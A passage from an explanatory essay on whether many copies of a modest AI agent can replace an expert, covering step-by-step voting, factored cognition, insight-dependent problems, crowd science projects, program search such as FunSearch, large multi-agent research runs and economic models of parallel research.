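Finally, voting only works if copies don't share their errors. Suppose the most common answer is wrong on one step in 1,000, on average. A 1,000-step job then has a 37% chance of containing no such step (0.999^1,000), and adding more voters can't raise the success rate above that. If even one step in a million had been like this, the Hanoi run would have had only about a 35% chance of success.

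The vote on one Hanoi step was close, and the copies needed 18 votes to settle it, because many of them mistook the largest disk on a peg, which is at the bottom, for the top one. These copies chose the same wrong move but wrote the resulting position in two different ways, so the system counted their votes as support for two different answers. If they had all written it the same way, the right answer might have been less likely to win.

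### When copies agree on the wrong move

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found many more hard steps in another puzzle. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue pieces stand at opposite ends of a row, with one empty cell between them, and must swap places by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, far fewer than the Hanoi run. The copies again received the method and made one move each. The table shows how often o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, completed the puzzle and how many tokens each attempt used.

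| Pieces per side | Moves | One vote per step | Lead of three votes | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% (0.3 million tokens) | 76% (1.0 million) | 100% (3.8 million) |
| 12 | 168 | 0% (0.4 million) | 16% (1.3 million) | 56% (5.6 million) |
| 13 | 195 | 0% (0.5 million) | 0% (1.5 million) | 76% (7.0 million) |

Voting helped at first but then failed completely. On most steps o4-mini made almost no errors, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. The usual mistake was to leave out one piece when writing down a long row of red ones.

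The last column is for Pushkin and Abbé's remedy. If the copies disagree about a step, the system asks for the next eight moves instead of one, starting from the current position or the one before it. It throws away sequences that contradict moves already made, and accepts a move once it leads by three votes. This helps because some steps are harder for a copy that starts there than for one that starts earlier. In one puzzle, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right half the time when starting from that position, but every time when starting two moves earlier. So the smallest possible step is not always the best one to give a copy. On the largest puzzle in the table, the remedy used almost five times as many tokens as voting, and it can't help if the first votes all agree on a wrong move.

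Pushkin and Abbé present this as a limit of the Hanoi method, but they didn't test the full method. Meyerson and colleagues' system rejected any position with a missing or repeated disk. A similar rule for Checkers Jumping, which would take a line or two of code, would reject any row with a missing piece and so remove the most common error before the vote. Pushkin and Abbé's wider point still holds, because in many jobs the copies share errors that no simple rule can detect. They also found that the hard steps mostly differed between models, so a vote among several models might get some of those steps right.

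### Less tidy work

Work that involves judgement can sometimes be cut up as well. In *SCOPE*, Mazza and Levi (2026) had AI systems judge whether conversations and agents' actions obeyed a written policy. For example, a policy might require a hospital's chatbot to pass a patient to a member of staff after two complaints about the same booking. A cheap model can check whether each message is a complaint about a booking, and ordinary code can count the answers. On four tasks, programs of this kind, running entirely on cheap models, were about as accurate as leading reasoning models at a fraction of the cost. Their verdicts also varied less between runs.

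Strong models wrote each program, including the questions the cheap models answered, then looked for cases where it departed from the policy and revised it. Another strong model applied the full policy to decide the right verdict in each new case. The programs contained more questions when the model answering them was weaker. A mediocre agent can therefore take over more of this work if a better one first divides it into smaller steps, and the firm only has to pay for the better one once per policy.

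*MOOSE-Star* (2026) applies the same approach to scientific hypotheses that combine several ideas. If a model has a 5% chance of finding each of three ideas, it finds all three together in one of every 8,000 attempts. If it can look for them one at a time and recognise each one, it needs about sixty attempts. But the researchers checked the attempts against a hypothesis they already knew, which a scientist looking for a new one can't do.

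Splitting a job can make it less reliable, because each extra part can also fail. The planner in *Maestro Order* (2026), a system for coordinating AI models, therefore splits a job only if the parts are independent or have a clear order, and only if it can check each one. Otherwise, a single model attempts the whole job and the system checks the result.

### Factored cognition

Researchers tried dividing work into small steps among people before language models were good enough for such experiments. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had proposed that an agent could answer questions beyond its own ability by delegating parts of them to copies of itself, which could delegate in turn. Ought, a research organisation founded by Andreas Stuhlmüller, called this way of dividing up thinking factored cognition. It studied when a group can do complex intellectual work if each member sees only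 a small part of it.

Ought (2018) built two web applications for dividing problems into smaller parts. In Mosaic, people answered a question by asking narrower ones, which other people answered in the same way. Relay didn't impose this structure, so that Ought could see how people chose to divide a problem.

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* describes an experiment in which each person worked on a mathematics problem for ten minutes and left notes for the next. Some participants spent their turn tidying the notes and working out what to do next. The groups found the problems hard to solve, but the organiser thought the experiment was weak evidence on the larger question, because the choice of problems, the teams or the software could have caused the difficulty.

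Ought later moved from dividing up work to dividing up the checking of it. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, participants judged short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each person saw a single step, without the review or the other steps. Ought (2020) reports that participants did no better than chance when judging the main claim alone, but beat chance when the argument included one or two levels of supporting claims. They could recognise some false claims because a supporting step looked implausible. This is encouraging for checking, since one bad step is enough to reject an argument. However, somebody who had read the review still had to write the argument.

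### Whether some understanding has to sit in one mind

A common objection to factored cognition is that an expert's understanding can't be split into pieces. Someone who has studied a subject for ten years notices connections between facts that nobody thought to write down together. A person with ten minutes and a page of notes can't learn the subject, and whoever wrote the notes may not know which details will matter later.

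The hospital's fault could be an example of this. Suppose the software has 1,000 functions (small blocks of code), and each looks reasonable in isolation, but two of them lose an appointment when they run at the same moment. A copy that reads only one function will find nothing wrong, while the engineer may remember that those two change the same record. Copies could instead check all 499,500 pairs of functions. At a cent per pair, this would cost about $5,000, the same as five days of the engineer's time. If the copies wrongly reported a problem in 1% of pairs, the engineer would also have to read about 5,000 false alarms. If the fault involved three functions, checking all of the roughly 166 million combinations would cost about $1.7 million.

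The usual reply is that understanding can be written down, given enough space and enough workers. Ought expected to need much larger trees of questions than its participants could produce, so failures in small human experiments don't rule the idea out. Meyerson and colleagues add that a computer already runs an AI model as simple operations on a chip, so the model's work can always be divided somehow, though those operations are far too small to describe usefully in words. The researchers leave open whether important problems can be divided into steps large enough to be practical, and whether somebody can find those steps with reasonable effort.

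Copies of an AI model also have advantages over Ought's participants. They know a lot about most subjects, and they can read far more than a page of notes in a few seconds. At the hospital, each copy could list the records that one function changes, and a program could then find the pairs of functions that change the same record. That might reduce half a million pairs to a few hundred, but only if somebody realises they should look for shared records.

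The hospital can test a proposed way of dividing the work by giving the engineer one of the pieces, with exactly the notes a copy would get. If the engineer can't do it either, the piece is missing something the work needs, and more votes from the copies won't provide it.

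## Jobs that depend on a single insight

In some jobs, nearly all the difficulty lies in having one idea. Suppose the hospital's booking software runs on two servers, and one server's clock is a few seconds slow. When two staff members change the same record in quick succession, the software keeps the change with the later time. The slow clock can give the newer change an earlier time, so the software discards some new appointments. Correcting the clock takes five minutes. But the code does what its programmers intended, so a copy could read every line without finding a mistake. The engineer has seen a slow clock cause this problem before and thinks to check for one within the hour.

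An insight step is one that a weak agent almost never produces and that gives no sign of partial progress. For example, when several copies are looking for the cause of a fault, one that suspects the database is no closer to the answer than one that suspects the printer, and neither learns anything that would help the others decide where to look.

In a 1987 experiment, the psychologists Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe asked people every 15 seconds how close they felt to solving a problem. The ratings rose gradually on algebra problems, but on puzzles that depend on a single insight they hardly rose until just before the person found the answer.

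### Small chances, missing ideas and long chains

Copies can fail at an insight step for three reasons, and adding more of them helps with only one.

The chance that one attempt suggests comparing the clocks may be small but not zero. If it is one in 10,000, about 23,000 attempts give a 90% chance that at least one copy makes the suggestion. At a dollar each, those attempts cost as much as 23 days of the engineer's time. If the chance were one in a billion, the attempts needed would cost $2.3 billion. Voting would be useless because the right idea would get very few votes. The staff might still find it, because a program could group the 23,000 suggestions, most of which would be repeats.

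The hospital can also raise the chance of finding the fault by listing everything the software depends on, such as disks, cables, clocks and printers, and giving each item to a different copy, which is told to assume the fault lies there. With 200 items, this costs about $200, but it works only if the list includes clocks, since the fault is in one.

Each copy's chance of finding the insight may instead be zero, because the copies lack a fact or a concept. If they don't know about the second server because no document mentions it, giving them access to the machines may solve the problem. A missing concept is harder to supply because nobody knows to ask for it. If every copy assumes that all computers agree on the time, adding more copies won't correct the assumption.

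The chance that a copy produces the insight is rarely zero, because a model that picks tokens at random gives almost any text some probability. But the chance can be so small that in practice it never happens. If an idea takes ten tokens, and the model would pick each of them once in 1,000 times, a copy would write all ten once in 10^30 attempts.

Even many failed attempts can't show for certain whether an agent has a small chance of success or none. If n attempts have all failed, the chance of success per attempt is probably below 3/n, because an agent with a higher chance would fail all n attempts less than 5% of the time. After 3,000 failures, the chance could still be one in 1,000.

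The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* reports that on biology problems none of the selected experts had solved, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 29.6% of the time and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 5.2% of the time. Haiku's average could mean a small chance on every problem, in which case 44 attempts at each would solve 90% of them, or certain success on a few and none on the rest. On the problems that experts could solve, Mythos Preview made five attempts at each and almost always got all five right or all five wrong, which is closer to the second pattern. But five attempts are too few to rule out a small chance of success, since an agent with a 10% chance on each attempt fails all five 59% of the time.

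Finally, the idea may lie at the end of a long chain, where each test depends on the result of the one before. The time a job takes is then

time = t₀ + m/N,

where t₀ is the time for the chain of steps that must happen in order, m is the amount of work that copies can share, and N is the number of copies. The table uses t₀ = 10 hours and m = 1,000 hours.

| Copies | Time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,010 hours |
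| 10 | 110 hours |
| 100 | 20 hours |
| 1,000 | 11 hours |
| 10,000 | 10.1 hours |

This is Amdahl's law expressed in hours instead of ratios. An engineer who needs eight hours will finish before the agents, however many copies the hospital runs. Experts also often need fewer sequential steps, because experience lets them skip tests whose results they can guess.

Copies can sometimes finish a series of dependent steps faster by preparing for every possible result. If a job consists of ten one-hour tests, each with two possible outcomes that determine the next test, 1,023 copies can run every test that might be needed at once and finish in an hour. Twenty such tests would take about a million copies. The method fails if nobody can list the possible outcomes in advance, which is usual when the next step depends on an unexpected result.

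### The Ortega hypothesis

The history of science includes many ideas that somebody had to have first. In *The Revolt of the Masses* (1930), the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science had progressed largely through the work of "men astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre". He was criticizing narrow specialists, who could do useful research by applying standard methods in a tiny field. Sociologists later used the name "Ortega hypothesis" for the claim that science advances through small contributions from many scientists, which great scientists then use.

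In *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972), the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested the claim that modest contributions matter to scientific progress by looking at which earlier work physicists cited. If the claim were true, important papers should have cited many modest contributions. The Coles found that a fairly small number of eminent physicists had produced most of the cited work, and that even minor papers relied disproportionately on these physicists' work. They suggested that science might progress just as fast with fewer scientists.

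Lutz Bornmann, Félix de Moya Anegón and Loet Leydesdorff (2010) came to a similar conclusion in a much larger study. They compared the most-cited 1% of papers published in 2003 with medium-impact papers from the same year, across the life, health, physical and social sciences. In every field, the most-cited papers referred more often to earlier work that was itself highly cited.

Michael and Barbara MacRoberts objected in the 1980s that citations are a poor record of influence. In the papers they checked on the history of genetics, the reference lists covered only about 30% of the earlier work those papers evidently used. Researchers often don't cite sources for routine measurements and methods, or they cite a review instead of the original work. They also tend to credit a famous scientist for an idea that several people had. All of this would make modest contributors look less important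 than they were.

Neither side's figures show what would have happened without the eminent scientists. In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and natural selection. This suggests that once the groundwork exists, a competent person's chance of having the idea may be small but not tiny. But calculus was discovered by Newton and Leibniz, so the list is weak evidence of what mediocre people can discover.

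The citation evidence tends to count against the strong form of the hypothesis. It is weaker evidence against using many copies of a mediocre agent, because much of what less distinguished scientists do is additive work, such as collecting measurements, which copies may do well. But it gives no reason to expect that copies will supply the ideas.

### Polymath and Foldit

In January 2009, the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could solve a hard problem by thinking aloud together online. He gave three reasons why it might. Having the right idea often takes luck, and more people have more chances to be lucky. Different people know different things. They also differ in temperament, so some suggest ideas and others find the flaws. The first reason would apply just as much to copies of one model, but the copies have little of the variety that the other two require.

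The first Polymath project looked for a simpler proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Roughly, the theorem states that anyone who fills a fixed share of the cells on a many-dimensional noughts-and-crosses board must complete a line if the board has enough dimensions. In about six weeks, 27 people wrote about 800 substantive comments and found a proof. Gowers and Terence Tao, both winners of the Fields Medal, were among the most active. In a 2011 study of the project, Justin Cranshaw and Aniket Kittur found that a few participants wrote most of the content, but almost all participants contributed something influential. Cranshaw and Kittur also credited the project's leaders with much of its success.

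A later project shows more clearly what the group added. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, then a little-known lecturer, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are less than 70 million apart. A Polymath group refined his argument and reduced the gap to 4,680. James Maynard, working alone, then reduced it to 600 with a new method, and the group combined his ideas with its own to reach 246. Individuals supplied both new methods, and the group was very good at improving a number that everyone could see, a task that allows plenty of partial progress.

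Polymath also had failures that more participants would probably not have prevented. In 2010 a group worked on a problem by Paul Erdős about sequences of plus and minus ones, and reduced it to a special case before getting stuck. Tao solved it in 2015, using the group's reduction and techniques that grew out of new work by Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł. A reader's comment on Tao's blog had suggested the connection, which nobody could have made in 2010 because the techniques didn't exist yet.

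Foldit, an online game that University of Washington researchers released in 2008, drew on a much larger crowd. Players fold a picture of a protein, a long molecule whose shape determines what it does, and the game scores each shape by its estimated energy. Most players had little training in biochemistry. In 2011 Firas Khatib and colleagues reported that in about three weeks, players had modeled an enzyme from a monkey virus accurately enough for scientists to work out its structure, after more than ten years of failed attempts.

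Experts had already written the scoring program, collected the X-ray data and chosen the puzzle, and they used the data to confirm the answer. The players who succeeded were also better than average. They belonged to the Contenders, an experienced team whose members improved on each other's models. Foldit therefore worked partly by finding unusually good players among tens of thousands of people. A firm can't do this with copies of an agent because they all have the same ability.

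### Search with an exact score

A computer can sometimes replace an insight with many small improvements, if it can measure each one. Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with FunSearch, described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023).

Their best-known problem is to find the largest possible cap set, a set of points with no three on a line, in a grid with three positions along each of n dimensions. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, and the largest cap set anyone had found contained 496 of them. The researchers wrote a short program that adds points one at a time, always taking the allowed point with the highest priority. The model only had to write the function that sets the priorities.

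FunSearch ran each new function and counted the points in the resulting set. It kept the best functions, showed some of them to the model, and prompted it for a better version. It also maintained several separate populations of functions so that one early success wouldn't crowd out the rest. After about a million samples per experiment, FunSearch found a cap set with 512 points.

The researchers chose Codey because it was fast, though slower models wrote better programs. They found that the results didn't depend much on the model, as long as it had seen enough code. But only four of 140 experiments reached 512 points. At that rate, it would take about 80 experiments to have a 90% chance of reaching 512 at least once.

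FunSearch's result is good evidence that a modest model can beat human experts on one measure when it is sampled enough times. The method depends on a score that shows partial progress. A function that yields 480 points is visibly better than one that yields 470, so the model could build on it. If the only possible results had been "512" and "not 512", a million samples would probably have found nothing. FunSearch largely avoided the need for a single insight, and people had helped by choosing a program with one small part left to improve.

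AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, runs a loop similar to FunSearch's but uses stronger models and edits whole programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. According to the AlphaEvolve paper, the system needs only thousands of samples where FunSearch used millions, and unlike FunSearch, it benefits from larger models. In tests comparing versions of AlphaEvolve, results got worse when the researchers either used only a small model or stopped feeding earlier successes back to the model.

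*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), by Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and compared a strong model with a much cheaper one. The strong model usually needed fewer attempts, but on a fairly simple problem, the cheapest way to beat the best published result was to run the cheap model many times, for a few dollars in total. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only the strong model sometimes did worse than runs that included the cheap one, perhaps because the cheap model's odd suggestions added variety.

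A firm that can score its results exactly would therefore do well to start with cheap copies and switch to a better model when the score stops rising. The hospital could do this to speed up its booking software, since it can time every version. It can't score fixes for the lost appointments in the same way until somebody can reproduce the fault.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The largest group of agents known to have solved a famous problem worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The problem was whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven problems, including this one.

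OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the flow of a fluid initially at rest can break down under a smooth outside force. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward, becoming thinner and faster while its total energy stays finite. The terms that describe the motion grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth. The proof checker Lean has verified the result.

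On 1 September 2026, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem and some easier ones. For Navier–Stokes, it asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents then took about fifty hours to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction). OpenAI took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so it moved agents over from the other problems and gave them the Euler solution.

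The groups tried different approaches, and OpenAI later used its coding agent Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each and pass them on. The group that succeeded had received such a collection and had roughly 10,000 agents working at once. It had a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean.

OpenAI counted 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens in the work on Navier–Stokes, an average of 13 million tokens for each of 10,000 agents. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which implies about $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes. If all 10,000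 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, one agent would have needed a century to do the same amount of work.

None of this shows what mediocre copies can do, because the agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. During the work, OpenAI replaced it with a version that had trained for longer. OpenAI reports no run with 10,000 copies of a weaker model or with a single copy of the strong one, so nobody can say how much of the result came from the number of agents. The Euler proof used about a hundredth as many agents, which suggests that the quality of the model mattered a lot.

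The agents also had a promising strategy to start from. According to Quanta Magazine, most researchers in the field were using computer simulations to find flows that break down. Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed a different method in his 2021 dissertation and extended it with his adviser, Diego Córdoba. They layer infinitely many smooth solutions so that the combined flow breaks down. By 2023 they had made this work for a version of the Euler equations, but the combined outside force was too irregular to meet the terms of the prize. The remaining step, keeping the force smooth, was still extremely hard, but Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba had already supplied the unusual idea of building the flow this way.

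Another dispute concerns Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster published results the two had obtained with help from several AI models, including OpenAI's. By 22 August they had a proof, verified in Lean, that the Euler equations with an outside force can break down. They were still trying to make the proof readable when OpenAI heard of their progress.

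Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleges OpenAI then turned to the outside force, a part of the problem that researchers had often ignored. According to Quanta Magazine, he also seemed to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have had access to the pair's work. OpenAI denied all the allegations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

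OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort, but says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. It also points out that the proofs differ and that its own Euler result has no outside force, and it recognises the pair's priority on the version with an outside force.

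The dispute matters here because a hint can remove a step that requires insight. An agent that knows somebody has solved a problem, or knows which version of it was solved, has far fewer possibilities to search. OpenAI knew at least that somebody had succeeded. It may not have needed to know which version was solved, because it gave every version to separate groups.

### Anthropic's search for enzymes

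Two weeks later, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found an unknown enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme, a reverse transcriptase, copies RNA into DNA. Its gene sits next to a series of evenly spaced repeats, which resembles the pattern that led biologists to the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes agents that were given one instruction, to look for new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion groups of proteins. One agent did each task and another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks as they went. They found about 200,000 groups of the enzyme, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and wrote 19 reports for people to read. The search took 21.5 hours.

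An agent made the discovery during a detour from its main task. While reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme, it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before writing its report. Using many agents can help in a search like this because any one place in the database is unlikely to contain something strange, and hundreds of agents can look in far more places than one biologist. People had to read only 19 reports.

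People disagree about how much of the work Claude did. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says its scientists gave "only high-level direction". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) compares this with the company's technical report, which says that the search ran without human intervention, but that the authors then directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the discovery was "mostly, though not entirely" Claude's.

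Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told the New York Times that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team hadn't published this, but it had shared unpublished information with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre wondered whether that information had ended up in a later model's training data. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them.

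If the agents had drawn on the Copenhagen team's work, or if somebody had steered them towards these enzymes, humans would have done the hardest part of the search. No public evidence shows that either happened, but the single instruction named the family of enzymes to look at, which ruled out most of biology before the first agent started.

Other biologists questioned whether noticing the pattern was the hard part. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, quotes the view that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often easy, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Anthropic doesn't know what this system does, and its scientists haven't yet shown that the enzyme is active. Finding out will take laboratory experiments carried out by people, and each experiment may depend on the last. More copies could suggest more experiments, but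 they couldn't make the bacteria grow faster.

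## Measuring how many copies equal one expert, and what they cost

Even if at least one copy can complete each step of a job, a firm still has to decide how many copies to run. That depends on how much useful work each extra copy adds and how much the firm would gain by finishing sooner. Economists already had a formula for the useful work, which they used to study how much faster a country finds new ideas when it employs more researchers.

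### The parallel exponent

In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Charles Jones wrote the number of new ideas per year as

δ × R^λ × A^φ,

where R is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing ideas, φ describes how that stock helps or hinders further discoveries, and δ is a constant. The parallel exponent, λ, describes how well researchers work side by side. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to find twice as many ideas. Economists call this loss "stepping on toes", since some researchers unknowingly do the same work.

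Under the formula, N AI agents do N^λ times as much work as one agent in the same time. A job that takes one agent T hours therefore takes N agents T/N^λ hours. All N agents run for that long, so together they use N^(1 − λ) times as many tokens as one agent would.

### Ord's estimate for AI agents

The philosopher Toby Ord estimated λ for teams of AI agents in a 2026 post, *Swarm Scaling*. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475* that Ord found ten times as many agents are worth only three to five times as many tokens from a single agent, which puts λ between 0.48 and 0.70. Ord also found that a team of four needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to get the same result. Each member used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so the team could in theory finish in about half the time. This twofold speedup implies a λ of about 0.5, because 4^0.5 = 2.

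The table shows how speed and token use would change if λ stayed the same for larger teams. Each figure is a multiple of the value for one agent.

| Agents | Speed if λ = 0.5 | Tokens if λ = 0.5 | Speed if λ = 0.7 | Tokens if λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 25 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 32 | 126 | 7.9 |

At λ = 0.5, a hundred agents finish a job ten times as fast as one agent but cost ten times as much in total. If an agent costs a dollar an hour, a job that would take one agent 100 hours and $100 takes the hundred agents ten hours and $1,000. A firm would need 100 agents at λ = 0.5, or 27 at λ = 0.7, to equal an expert who does ten times as much work per hour as one agent.

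The formula also gives the best team size when delay has a price. If an agent costs g dollars an hour and each hour of delay costs w dollars, the total cost is lowest at

N = (w/g) × λ/(1 − λ).

At λ = 0.5, the number of agents that minimizes total cost is w/g. If the hospital loses $100 for each hour it waits (w) and an agent costs $1 an hour (g), it should run 100 agents. The 100-hour job then costs $2,000, half for the agents and half for the delay. With one agent it would cost $10,100, and with 1,000 agents about $3,500.

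Gote and colleagues' records of human programmers imply a λ of about 0.5 to 0.6, so AI agents seem to lose about as much by working in parallel as people do. *Avalon-M1* (2026) similarly found that as teams of AI agents grew, their code output increased less than proportionally and their number of public messages more than proportionally.

A single λ is unreliable for teams of every size. *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) compared teams of 5, 18 and 48 agents, each with two agents working in isolation, on enlarging the energy gap that stabilises an unusual state of electrons. At equal token use, a team of five's best result scored 12.1 against the isolated agents' 1.0 on one physical model and 3.4 against 3.2 on another. The larger teams scored lower than their isolated agents at equal token use. On the second model, 48 agents scored 1.4 against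 2.4.

The larger teams finished sooner and with better results. But the teams of 48 used at least 936 million tokens each, while a pair of isolated agents used at most 143 million. Nobody knows what the isolated agents would have found with as many tokens.

A fixed λ also can't describe a team that gets slower as it grows, which Gunther's law allows for. Extrapolating from small teams is risky too. Bertalanič and Fortuna used teams of up to five to predict how varied the answers of larger teams would be, and a simple power law was off by 32 to 41% on average, far more than their own formula. Variety of answers isn't the same as useful work, but the result is reason to doubt the bottom row of the table above.

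### Naam on harder problems

The technology writer Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents mostly add speed. They can solve many problems faster but help much less with problems one agent can't solve, and Naam thinks that gain may stop altogether. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models could make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems unless people find much better ways to divide the work. He also says he has fewer experiments to go on than he would like.

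This is compatible with Ord's estimate. Suppose each tenfold increase in the tokens given to one agent raises its score on a set of hard problems by five points. At λ = 0.5, a hundred agents match one agent with ten times as many tokens, so they also gain five points, and ten thousand agents gain ten points. The same teams could do ordinary work ten times and a hundred times as fast as one agent, so a large gain in speed can accompany a small gain in ability.

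Naam's conclusion is too pessimistic for tasks where answers can be checked reliably. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, 250 attempts repaired more than three times as many software faults as one attempt. His conclusion fits better where nobody can easily recognise a right answer, or where each copy has practically no chance of finding one.

Naam also cites figures from inside OpenAI, where tokens used per researcher rose by a factor of 124 but experiments per researcher rose by a factor of only 1.6. Treated as a parallel exponent, this would be about 0.1, far below Ord's range. But the researchers may have spent most of those tokens on other things, and experiments also need chips, which more tokens don't supply. The figures show that an organisation can use far more AI without getting much more of one particular output, but they are little evidence of how well agents work together.

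The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, wasn't sure how much the argument matters while the models keep improving so fast. A firm's estimate of the best number of copies may soon be out of date.

### Trammell's ceiling on parallel research

Trammell (2026), an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that there is a limit to how much research effort anyone can use at once. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to lower a robot factory's production costs. However many of today's engineers join the team, they won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. Somebody has to identify, install and test each improvement, and it will probably take several rounds of this to make a difference.

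In Jones's formula, by contrast, enough researchers can make progress as fast as one likes, even if λ is small. Trammell adds "parallelization technology", which is whatever lets people divide research, coordinate it and combine the results. Examples would include software for running teams of agents and a simulator that lets the factory's engineers test many changes at once. Useful research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology. If today's tools can use only 100 agents on a project and λ is 0.5, the project can go at most ten times as fast as with one agent, even if the firm runs a million.

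Part of this limit comes from serial depth. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulated searches in which each step builds on earlier ones, such as a search for a better way to train a language model. A typical search has about 723 steps in 17 layers, and the time per step ranges from one unit in the top layer to ten in the deepest. By these figures, one agent needs about 3,000 units to do all the steps, but the longest chain takes about 94 however many agents there are, so no team could finish everything more than about 33 times as fast as one agent.

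Chai scores a team on the share of steps it finishes and on the best result it finds. A team can do well on the first score and badly on the second, because the best results tend to come late in a chain. Chai based the simulation partly on two real searches, one for a way to train a language model and one for a way to train an image generator. The best result was 94% of the way down the chain of steps in one and 92% in the other, so agents that each explored a few early steps would have missed both.

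Trammell's main concern is what happens once AI does all the research that improves AI. Better algorithms then let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. He describes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the ceiling makes no difference. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends only on how fast ideas get harder to find, as in the older models.
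- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates without limit, but takes longer to do so.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

Trammell doesn't know which case is right and says researchers have barely studied the question. He expects agents to be easier to coordinate than people, which could raise the ceiling a lot, but only once. But he also thinks today's copies are too alike, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

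### Where Ord, Naam and Trammell conflict

Ord measures the time and tokens a team needs to get a result that one agent could also get. Naam considers the hardest problem a team can solve. Trammell asks how fast research can go as the number of researchers keeps growing. All three could be right about the same team, since a hundred copies might finish ten times as fast as one, solve few problems that one couldn't, and be near the point where adding more stops helping.

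Ord and Trammell disagree about very large teams. With a fixed λ of 0.5, going from 10,000 agents to a million makes the work ten times faster, but if Trammell is right, adding agents eventually stops speeding up the work. Experiments with a few agents can't settle this, because a ceiling at 1,000 agents wouldn't affect a team of ten.

Ord and Naam disagree about what the diminishing returns mean for AI research. According to Clark, Ord had hoped that λ would be lower for AI agents than for people, because that would have made runaway AI improvement less likely, but concluded that it isn't. Suppose that doubling the quality of algorithms doubles the number of AI researchers, which speeds up research by a factor of 2^λ. The doubling also uses up the easier ideas, which slows research by a factor of 2^b, so progress accelerates only if λ is greater than b. From historical growth rates, we can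 work out only the ratio λ/b for human researchers. If that ratio is 1.2 and λ is 0.6 for people, b is 0.5. AI researchers would then speed up their own progress if their λ were also 0.6, but not if it were 0.4.

Naam thinks this kind of model overstates the gain because it counts a thousand copies as a large amount of research, when they may be stuck on the same hard problem. The disagreement is mostly about whether AI research needs a lot of competent work or a few rare ideas, and λ measures only how well copies share competent work.

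### How to run a fair test

Suppose the hospital has kept records of forty past software faults and their correct repairs. It can use them to compare the copies with its engineer, but it should choose the measure, the budget and the checker before the first run. A team can easily win on one measure and lose on another. Lin's four runs at Cursor all passed the whole database test, but the most expensive cost eight times as much as the cheapest.

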